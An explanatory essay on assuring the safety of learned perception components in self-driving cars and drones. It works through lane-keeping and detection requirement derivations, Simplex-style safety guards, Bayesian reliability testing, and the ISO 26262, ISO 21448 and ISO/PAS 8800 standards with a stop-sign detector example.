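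In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of the test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000. For crowded scenes they had only 67 test frames, so the allowance for sampling error was larger and the chance was about 1 in 490. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the calculated risk, although the detector missed the car slightly less often in them. More test frames might remove most of that risk without any change to the detector.

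The calculated crash rate for the whole situation is at most 2.2 per 10 million frames. At ten frames a second, that is one crash in about 126 hours of driving, which no carmaker would accept. The true rate should be lower because Salay and colleagues chose cautious figures throughout. They present the case as a demonstration, which is useful because an engineer can see which number to improve.

The calculation depends on misses being independent from frame to frame, which Salay and colleagues assume for typical cars but not for unusual ones. As with the yellow vests, a detector that misses an odd-looking car once will probably keep missing it. Their other example is an oncoming car that the detector puts in the wrong place. Raindrops cause a new error in each frame, but a reflective surface causes the same error every time. If misses persist through the whole approach, the chance of a dangerous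 sequence in ordinary scenes rises from 1 in 87,000 to 6.7 per cent, an increase of about 5,800 times.

### From lane departure to an accuracy figure

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces a safety requirement for lane centring from the whole system down to the neural network. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. The network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

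| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's lateral position exceeds 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker relies on earlier markings for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy is at least 0.889 |
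| Network | Recall is above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Network | The mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 m |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the network gets right. Recall is the share of real markings that it detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

The upper rows are plausible. A centred car has 0.95 metres between its side and the edge of the lane, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The study equates 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, or 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car covers 44 metres in that time. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivation of these figures to a later paper.

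The network's requirement is derived from a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of failure over 143 frames. If p is the network's chance of getting a frame wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of 143 wrong frames in a row is p¹⁴³. Setting this equal to the limit gives p = 0.862. A network that was wrong in 86 frames out of 100 would therefore pass, which is absurd for a safety requirement.

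Shahbeigi and colleagues do not use that figure, because consecutive camera images resemble each other. They assume instead that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05, a model they call conservative, and report that p must then be below 0.027. This gives a required accuracy of 0.973, but they set the requirement at 0.889, which allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times that limit.

### Where the derivation cannot be reproduced

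The study does not give the formula behind 0.027, and the most obvious calculation produces a different number. If the failure rate starts at p and grows by 5 per cent a frame, it reaches p × 1.05¹⁴³ after 143 frames. Keeping that below the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires p to be no more than about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

A different formula does give 0.027. It multiplies the chances for all 143 frames and makes each chance 5 per cent larger than the one before:

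p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But the terms in this product stop being probabilities, because the chance of a wrong frame starts at 0.027, passes 1 after about 75 frames and reaches 27 by the last one. The chance has to be capped at 1, and p can then be as high as 0.24. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed factor of 1.05. With 1.03, the uncapped formula would give 0.106.

Shahbeigi and colleagues give no calculation for the final threshold of 0.889. They say they balanced the stricter figure against validation results and other protections in the design. That may be sensible engineering, but a reader can't tell how much each protection contributes, and the purpose of the study was to make requirements traceable. Putting the corresponding error rate of 0.111 into the uncapped formula gives a "probability" far above 1.

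The study's derivation of its recall and precision requirements has a similar gap. It starts from the limits that the network may report no marking in at most 79.8 per cent of frames and that the error rate may not exceed 0.027. The first figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so here the calculation does treat frames as independent. Together, the limits would allow a recall as low as 0.882 and a precision as low as 0.866. The published requirements are stricter, and the study does not show the step that leads to them.

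The recall and precision requirements also make the accuracy requirement redundant. If engineers measure all three on the same frames, a network with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 makes at most 0.104 errors for each correct detection. Its accuracy is then at least 0.906, above the required 0.889. The network can still be wrong in up to 9.4 per cent of frames, more than three times the derived bound of 2.7 per cent.

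The last requirement has a simpler problem with its units. The study limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but the mean squared error of a distance is in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the intended 0.66 metres. The limit should probably be 0.66², or 0.44 square metres.

Testing against these figures also requires dependable labels, because a network's score measures its agreement with the people who labelled the images. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time on average. Lane markings are surely easier to label than web pages, but a precision of 0.995 allows only one false detection in 200, so a few careless labels could decide whether a network passes.

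### Independent errors and persistent ones

These gaps matter more because accuracy is the wrong thing to specify. The same accuracy is compatible with very different chances of a long run of errors. At an error rate of 0.111, if errors are independent, the chance that 143 particular frames are all wrong is 0.111¹⁴³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷, so it would practically never happen, even with 360,000 frames in an hour. If an error always persists once it has begun, the chance is 0.111, or one in nine.

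Real networks fall somewhere in between. A simple model adds one number, r, the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another wrong one. The chance that 143 particular consecutive frames are all wrong is then p × r¹⁴², because the first has to be wrong and the error has to continue 142 times.

| Chance that a wrong frame is followed by another | All 143 wrong, error rate 0.027 | All 143 wrong, error rate 0.111 |
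|---|---|---|
| Same as for any frame (independent) | 5 × 10⁻²²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 90 per cent | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 95 per cent | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99 per cent | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| 100 per cent | 0.027 | 0.111 |

The disputed error rate, 0.027 or 0.111, matters less than r, the persistence of the errors. Cutting the error rate from 0.111 to 0.027 raises the maximum r that keeps the network below the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ only from 87 to 88 per cent. A small rise in r, however, makes a dangerous run thousands of times more likely.

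An r of 87 or 88 per cent means that errors last about eight frames on average, during which the car travels roughly 2.5 metres. Many causes of error on a highway last longer: a line left over from roadworks, a stretch of worn paint or a joint in the concrete can continue for more than 44 metres, and low sun can last for an hour. In the study's growth model, the chance of a second wrong frame is only 5 per cent higher than the chance of the first, whereas a leftover line raises it at once from a few per cent to near certainty.

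The hourly limit is stricter still. The figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one run of 143 frames, but the vehicle requirement applies to a full hour, in which a run could begin at many points. With an error rate of 0.027 and an r of 90 per cent, a dangerous run would begin about once every 3,200 hours, whereas the perception requirement allows one in about 200 million hours.

Shahbeigi and colleagues write that failures triggered by specific inputs, blind spots or gaps in the data can persist with certainty, and that developers must eliminate them because probabilities alone can't deal with them. If validation finds a reproducible failure, developers must repeat the safety process. They also propose dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, such as sun and rain, and attaching requirements to each until the sets cover everything relevant to the network. This would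 expose a network that does well on average but fails whenever the road is wet, though it would miss a failure caused by a condition that nobody thought to separate.

A better requirement would directly limit the length of error runs for each set of conditions. Engineers could measure run length on continuous recordings of driving, but not on shuffled test images. They still could not demonstrate the required rate by driving alone, because they would need about 640 million hours without a dangerous run to show with 95 per cent confidence that such runs occur less than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. They might also have to repeat the test after retraining the network.

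### Consequences for the strong form

The derivation supports the weak form of the argument, because the limits on the car's estimated position would be the same if a hand-written program found the lane markings.

The strong form needs the next step to work the same way, and a defender could argue that it does. Bugs in ordinary software also persist, since a program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time. Engineers therefore don't usually give software a permitted error rate. They look for the faults and remove them, as Shahbeigi and colleagues demand for persistent errors in a network.

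This network's requirement differs in permitting errors in up to one frame in nine, or about one in eleven once recall and precision are included. Engineers accept such a rate because they can't write down what every lane marking looks like and then check the network against it. They have to assume that most of the permitted errors are brief and scattered, but the accuracy figure is no evidence of that. They can't check this by reading the network, as the lander's engineers could with their code, so they have to find out from recordings which errors persist and on which roads.

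*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues on similar grounds that existing safety frameworks need revision. Its case studies examine perception components that require only ordinary quality management under the usual classification, and it finds that their deficiencies can still have critical consequences for safety. Developers could miss such deficiencies in a lane detector if they relied on average accuracy. Treating a learned component exactly like other software might work if the component is simple enough to specify completely, but for lane detection, engineers need evidence about data and persistent errors that the methods for other software don't require.

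## Safety guards that do and do not depend on learned perception

When engineers can't show that a network is accurate enough, they can try to build a system that stays safe when the network is wrong. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International recommend this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (revised June 2025). They compare an uncrewed aircraft that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary set by map coordinates, with a self-driving car among other road users. A learned component may steer either vehicle. But conventional instruments can measure the aircraft's distance from its boundary, while the car usually needs more machine learning to detect what is around it.

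### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assurance, the work of building justified confidence that a system is safe. The dependability perspective requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component works and how it can fail. Nobody understands a large network that well, so engineers place little trust in it and surround it with guards that they can assure. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance of the learned component itself, through evidence about its data, training and tests.

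York's AMLAS guidance belongs to the trustworthiness perspective, and aviation is moving partly in that direction. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, reports that European and US guidance puts learned components through a development process with independent verification, as does a joint standard that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are preparing.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a two-page position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and argue that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy provide little credible assurance. In their longer report, however, they accept that many systems need both perspectives, because a guard often can't perceive its surroundings without machine learning.

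The dependability perspective resembles how engineers already handle bought-in software. A company that buys an operating system or a library often can't see how the supplier developed it. Engineers call such a product software of unknown pedigree. They limit what it can affect, check its outputs, and keep a simpler component ready to take over.

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, was in use before deep learning became common. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while a system was running. It serves the same purpose with a learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation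 Models* (2026) explains that engineers use the guard to restrict the controller's authority, not to make the controller verifiable.

### What a guard has to know

A guard judges each proposed action against a model of the surroundings, so its checks are only as good as that model.

Suppose the aircraft is flying straight at its geofence at 50 metres per second. If it banks at 45 degrees, its turn has a radius of about 255 metres. A reaction time of half a second adds 25 metres, and position error might add 10. The guard can let the learned component steer while the fence is more than 290 metres ahead, then turn the aircraft away. A real guard would also allow for wind, but the calculation would still be short.

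Satellite navigation and inertial sensors give the guard the aircraft's position and speed, and engineers know how large the errors in these measurements can be. Engineers can also read the guard's code, test it at every kind of boundary and perhaps prove it correct. This makes it an assured guard, which engineers can trust on conventional evidence whatever the learned component does. The XQ-58A's automatic trip had the same advantage because it depended on speed and altitude. But the assurance covers only keeping the aircraft inside the fence. To keep it away from other aircraft there, the guard would have to know where they are.

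The guard for a car can use equally simple arithmetic. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 24 metres to stop. The guard could brake whenever the nearest object in the car's path is closer than that. But if a network supplies the guard's model, the network might miss a pedestrian 24 metres ahead and report a stationary van at 80 metres as the nearest object. The guard would then let the car continue, even though its own code has no fault.

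A guard that depends on learned perception is unassured, because errors in perception become errors in its check. If a car's planner and its guard use the same network, the guard provides no protection against hitting a pedestrian that the network misses. A separate network helps only when the two networks make different mistakes.

Engineers who base the safety case on an assured guard, as with the XQ-58A's protective measures, can retrain the learned component without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this benefit "separation" and points out that a common way of certifying guards removes it.

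Separation can fail when a guard sees only part of its surroundings. Suppose engineers measure how often a car's guard misses pedestrians while the car drives with one planner. They then install a new planner that passes closer to parked vans, where pedestrians are harder to see. The measured miss rate no longer applies, even though the guard hasn't changed. The geofence guard doesn't have this problem, because the choice of planner doesn't affect the accuracy of satellite navigation.

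### Partial remedies for the car

Engineers can give a car simple emergency braking that checks only whether something solid is in the way. Lidar measures distance directly, so conventional code can find an object without deciding whether it is a person or a bin. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) aims for verifiable collision avoidance even when the main obstacle detection fails.

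Such a guard might have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. She was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 29 metres away. Braking as hard as it could in the police tests, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres, which would have left the guard roughly 0.4 seconds to react. The system's changing classification of her would not have mattered.

A simple guard that brakes hard for every object it can't identify will sometimes brake needlessly. It also can't anticipate a child on the pavement running into the road, because that depends on recognising a child. And stopping isn't always safe, for example on a level crossing.

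Another remedy is to combine different sensors, or networks that different teams have trained on different data. According to *GURU*, the nuclear industry's main worry about several parts failing together is a software fault shared by identical copies, and its established defence is to use different designs. Different designs still don't fail independently. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which concerns pairs of protection systems, recounts Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation that some situations are harder than others for every version of a program. If one version fails, the situation was probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail too.

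Shared weaknesses can make two detectors much more likely to miss the same pedestrian. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Now suppose that all the misses fall among the hardest 1 per cent of pedestrians, such as people in dark clothes at night, and that each detector misses one in ten of them. Even if the errors are independent within that group, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

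*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared faults are common in learned components, and recommends combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor rather than just running several copies of one. Lidar, for instance, doesn't depend on daylight as a camera does. But engineers must then decide what a car does when its detectors disagree. If either detector alone can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for the false alarms of both. If both have to agree, the car fails to brake whenever either one misses a person.

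Engineers can also restrict the car to conditions in which perception is easier and, as the York researchers proposed for lane markings, gather separate evidence for each set of conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) develops a method of this kind, which estimates the probability that a learned component fails in each situation. The approach needs a lot of data. If each of 50 sets of conditions needs the 30,000 faultless trials that support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the total is 1.5 million trials. The car must also determine which conditions it is in. A clock and a map are enough to keep it off motorways at night, but it may need learned perception to detect glare or a wet road. These restrictions also limit where and when the company can offer its service.

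### How far testing can go

None of these remedies removes learned perception completely, so someone must still show that what remains is reliable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't do this when the permitted failure rate is very low. For catastrophic failures of airliner equipment, the permitted rate is usually about one in a billion flight hours. Since n trials without a failure support a failure rate of about 3/n, demonstrating this rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft.

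The figures for cars are less extreme. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the 2013 US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are at least that safe. To show that they are 100 times safer, a goal some companies have considered, it would need 27.5 billion miles.

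*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. That is almost exactly the lower figure, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the calculation assumes that no one dies and that neither the cars nor their surroundings change. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software, including after the San Francisco power cut.

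### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can get more out of a test if they have good reasons to trust the system before the test begins. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability based on earlier evidence, called the prior, and updates it as results arrive. The assessor usually has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence for a belief that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the belief that evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest.

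Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the benefit with the rule of thumb that, given enough prior confidence in a system, n hours without failure support a forecast of about 10n more failure-free hours. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the required confidence at a probability above 90 per cent that the software contains no dangerous faults.

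The mathematics comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Let P be the prior probability that the software has no such fault. If it has one, it fails at some unknown rate, and x is the chance that it nevertheless gets through n hours. After n hours without failure, the probability of surviving another 10n is

(P + (1 − P)x¹¹) / (P + (1 − P)x).

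Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a more complicated belief about the faulty case cannot give a smaller result. With P at 0.9, the worst x is about 0.78, which corresponds to software that fails once in roughly 4n hours. Software like this will probably pass the test and then fail during the forecast period. The formula still gives a 93 per cent chance of surviving that period.

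The table applies the same calculation to other priors.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Worst-case chance of surviving the next n hours | Worst-case chance of surviving the next 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 97 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 83 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 48 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

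Most of the confidence in a long forecast therefore comes from the prior. The test mainly protects against the prior being wrong and the software failing often.

Rushby and colleagues suggest that aircraft certification already works this way, though nobody states it in these terms. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, compared with perhaps 1,000 before certification. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports a longer forecast for a larger fleet. If each forecast covers ten times the experience so far, five steps take the total from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million.

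### Where the prior confidence comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to justify a high P. A company may have built a series of similar products by the same process, none of which showed a dangerous fault. Or its engineers may use verification methods, such as mathematical proof, that are known to catch nearly all faults. Neither gives certainty, since an old product may contain a fault that nobody has found. But for a short program like the geofence guard, a P of 0.9 is at least arguable.

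It is hard to see what evidence could support such a P for a learned component. Similar networks have made many errors, and no method of proof covers a requirement like "report every pedestrian". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that the software of a self-driving car "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on machine learning. The requirement for York's lane-marking network permits an error in one frame out of nine, so its engineers expect faults. P is then zero, and the formula gives no guarantee.

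Zhao and colleagues relax the condition. Their assessor needs a prior probability that the car's failure rate is below some target, not that the car has no faults. In their example, the target is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers, and the company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
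|---|---|
| No prior (classical statistics) | 275 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million |

A strong prior cuts the testing by three quarters, but with a weak one the cautious method requires more testing than classical statistics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the strong prior could come from backing up the learned components with simple safety channels that contain no machine learning. Confidence would then depend on an assured guard, and the car has no such guard where guarding requires learned perception.

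The result is also sensitive to a single death, which raises the 69 million miles in their formula to about 1.6 billion. This happens because the assessor has no evidence about how far below the target the car's death rate might lie. The worst case puts all the prior confidence on a nearly perfect car, for which even one death would be almost impossible, so a death removes nearly all of that confidence.

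Retraining also requires more test driving. Suppose a company has driven 69 million miles without a death and then installs a new version of its software. If it is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs to drive about 19 million more miles. If it is only 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original 69 million. A company that retrains its network every few weeks would rarely finish a test before the next version was ready.

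In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a guard that monitors a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous, but many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Sorting the failures afterwards is hard because, if the guard brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

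### The answer to the systems argument

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that interactions between working parts cause many accidents, and in their position paper they ask engineers to consider failures that arise from a system's complexity as well as those of its components. But they object to the systems argument because they think learned components are now unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure too.

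Suppose a car's brake controller fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and its pedestrian detector misses one person in 100,000. If the car encounters 100 people an hour in a city, the detector makes a potentially dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as the brake controller fails. Leveson's emphasis on interactions makes most sense for systems whose parts are already very reliable, such as airliners.

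The driving record seems to count against this objection. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by researchers for US insurers, counts 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, though only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped.

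These are good results, but they are for whole cars that have several kinds of sensor and operate under restricted conditions. A car can have a low crash rate because its perception seldom errs or because the rest of the system compensates when it does. The figures are therefore compatible with Bloomfield and Rushby's view, and they support the claim that engineers can build a fairly safe system around an imperfect network.

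The objection barely affects the weak form of the systems argument. Engineers need a hazard analysis to decide what a guard should prevent, and STPA can provide one for both the aircraft and the car. But STPA doesn't show how often the guard will have to act because the detector missed a pedestrian. An analyst who uses STPA for the car therefore needs an estimate of the detector's error rate as well as the diagram of control loops.

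The strong form is harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards because they think the usual ways of verifying software fail for learned components. A defender could reply that guarding an untrusted part is an ordinary method, long used for bought-in software. This reply works well for the aircraft, although it means accepting that engineers certify the guard and leave the network unverified. For the car, it works only where simple braking and similar measures are enough. In other situations the guard depends on its own network, so engineers need the kind of evidence about learned components that the guard was meant to make unnecessary.

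## ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive standard for AI components

Carmakers that can't guard against every perception error need an accepted way to show that a learned component is good enough. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification for this, ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. ISO 21448, on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation.

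### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation occurs (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest).

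The standard gives the levels in a table, but engineers can get the same result by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives QM, for "quality management", which requires no safety measures beyond ordinary quality control. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, lists level D for an airbag that inflates for no reason and level B for failed brake lights.

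The level determines how rigorously engineers must work. Part 6 of the standard, on software, follows the V-model, in which engineers work down from requirements through the architecture to individual units of code, then test in the reverse order, checking each stage against its specification. Tables list methods for each step and show how strongly each method is recommended at each level. For handling errors, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced functions) at levels C and D, and independent parallel redundancy only at D.

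Most perception errors fall under ISO 21448, which has no integrity levels. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, such as a camera that can't pick out an obstacle in certain light, and for the triggering conditions that make them dangerous, such as a low sun. They then set a criterion for the remaining risk, for instance that the car be no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and divide it into targets they can test in simulation and on the road.

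STPA can be used with both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. An annex to ISO 21448 gives guidance on using it. ISO 26262 leaves the choice of analysis method open, and its users have mostly chosen fault trees and FMEA. At the car supplier Continental, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used STPA to identify losses and hazards and draw the control structure, rated the hazards for severity and exposure under ISO 26262, then returned to STPA to identify unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. STPA and ISO 26262 define a hazard differently. In ISO 26262 a hazard has to come from malfunctioning behaviour, so an analyst who follows the definition strictly would leave out the case of a car whose parts all work but which still drives into someone.

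### How well the old methods fitted

Before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked which software methods in the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262 would work for a learned component. Part 6 of that edition lists 75 methods, and 34 of them apply to single units of software, the level at which they assumed engineers would use machine learning.

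About 40 per cent of those 34, or roughly 14, made no sense for a trained model. The rule against reusing a variable name for different purposes, for example, doesn't apply because a network has no named variables. Other methods could work after some adaptation, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together. The rest applied unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Engineers can test a network at the limits of its input range without knowing how it works, and can inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random. But most of the highly recommended methods that carried over were for the lower integrity levels, where they matter least.

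Salay and colleagues saw a deeper conflict between machine learning and the V-model, which assumes that engineers can specify a unit's behaviour completely. They doubted that anyone could fully define "pedestrian". Engineers can specify some properties, such as a height below nine feet, and use them to reject false detections, but they need examples for the rest. Salay and colleagues recommended requiring conventional programming wherever a function can be fully specified, and relaxing the demand for a complete specification elsewhere. They also wanted the standard to state the intent of each method instead of its details, and to discourage end-to-end driving systems, which have no separate units to check.

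They came close to the strong form of the argument on failure analysis, which they thought could stay as it was. Training introduces new kinds of fault, such as a bad training set, but the existing analysis still applied because, in their view, the resulting failure is always a wrong output for some input, as with most software. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in Part 6 for supervised learning and added new ones where it found gaps.

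*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) shows the same division in a real product, Baidu's Apollo 7.0 driving software. It considers a hypothetical deployment on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. The researchers carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, used fault trees to break the resulting safety goals down by component, and wrote separate requirements for ordinary software and for machine learning. They then searched Apollo's documents and code for design decisions that would satisfy each requirement.

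In a follow-up journal article in 2024, the researchers reported that the design met 38 of 58 requirements. It met every requirement for ordinary software, so all 20 unmet ones concerned machine learning. The researchers assessed the design only on paper. Nobody tested whether the 38 measures work, and the researchers could not count any steps Baidu had taken in training its networks but never published.

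### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It mainly covers machine learning and offers no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a program that helps engineers write code.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as something that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that this definition covers every learned component and some older expert systems but excludes programs that only follow preset rules. The definition in the European Union's AI Act is broader and could cover a complicated rule-based program. Nolte and colleagues add that systems that keep learning on the road may need requirements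 beyond those in ISO/PAS 8800.

A single function can fall under several standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its model, while ISO 26262 still covers the function around them. The study does not apply ISO 21448 because the estimator uses no complex sensors. Engineers would need all three standards for a pedestrian detector.

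The AI safety lifecycle begins once engineers have analysed the whole vehicle and allocated safety requirements to the AI system. They refine these into AI safety requirements, choose a design, prepare the data, train the model, verify and validate the result, and monitor the system after release. Throughout, they build an assurance argument, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this work as spanning the entire life of the system. Engineers expect to repeat the cycle several times, because a failed test may require them to revise the data or even the vehicle's requirements.

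### A stop-sign detector, stage by stage

A month after the specification, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, who helped write York's AMLAS guidance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) covers one pass through the lifecycle, up to verification, for a network that detects traffic signs in camera images. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it by type. An object database combines these detections over time, and a decision component uses the database to control the car.

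| Stage | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| Allocated to the detector | It detects stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of one |
| Allocated to the detector | It reports a stop sign where there is none in fewer than 1 per cent of frames |
| Allocated to the detector | It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Refined for the network | Its mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90 |
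| Refined for the network | It keeps this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Set for the data | The images cover every viable combination of those conditions |

The allocated requirements come from the vehicle's hazard analysis. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then work out how often the network may miss a sign in a single frame. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes ten frames a second records about 58 of them over 80 metres, so the car can tolerate missing the sign in a few of them. Hawkins gives neither the acceptable number of missed signs nor the calculation behind the 95 per cent figure. The figure is also an average over frames, so a network could meet it while missing one stop sign in 20 in every frame. The lane-keeping requirement has the same weakness.

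The limit on false detections is loose. At ten frames a second, one false frame in 100 means a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average, which the object database has to discard. Hawkins also words the limit ambiguously. The component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which someone could read as permission to be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

Next, the engineers turn the allocated requirements into a measure that they can use in training. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it rises when a network finds more signs or raises fewer false alarms. Hawkins uses this score to stand for all three allocated requirements and says that engineers must justify the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 is too low. A network that finds 90 per cent of the stop signs, never raises a false alarm and can't find the other signs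 at any setting scores exactly 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the 95 per cent requirement allows.

Hawkins then sets requirements for the data under four headings that York's engineers also use: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For example, the images must resemble those from the car's camera, and each box must enclose the entire sign even if a branch covers part of it. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, all from German roads, although the car will drive in Britain. The engineers remove the signs that Britain doesn't use, merge the rare wildlife warnings into one type and discard surplus speed limits. The dataset has too few pictures of heavy rain, so they make more with generative AI and check a random sample.

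Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, make 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 types would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations can't occur, but many of the rest would have only artificial images or none. A single picture of a damaged stop sign in fog can also meet this requirement, but it is little evidence of how a model will handle another such sign.

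The engineers train many candidate networks and use a set of held-back images to choose the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms. That network may have scored well partly by luck with those images, so Hawkins has other people assemble a separate verification set. It includes extra images from the extremes of each range and combinations that drivers find difficult, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light.

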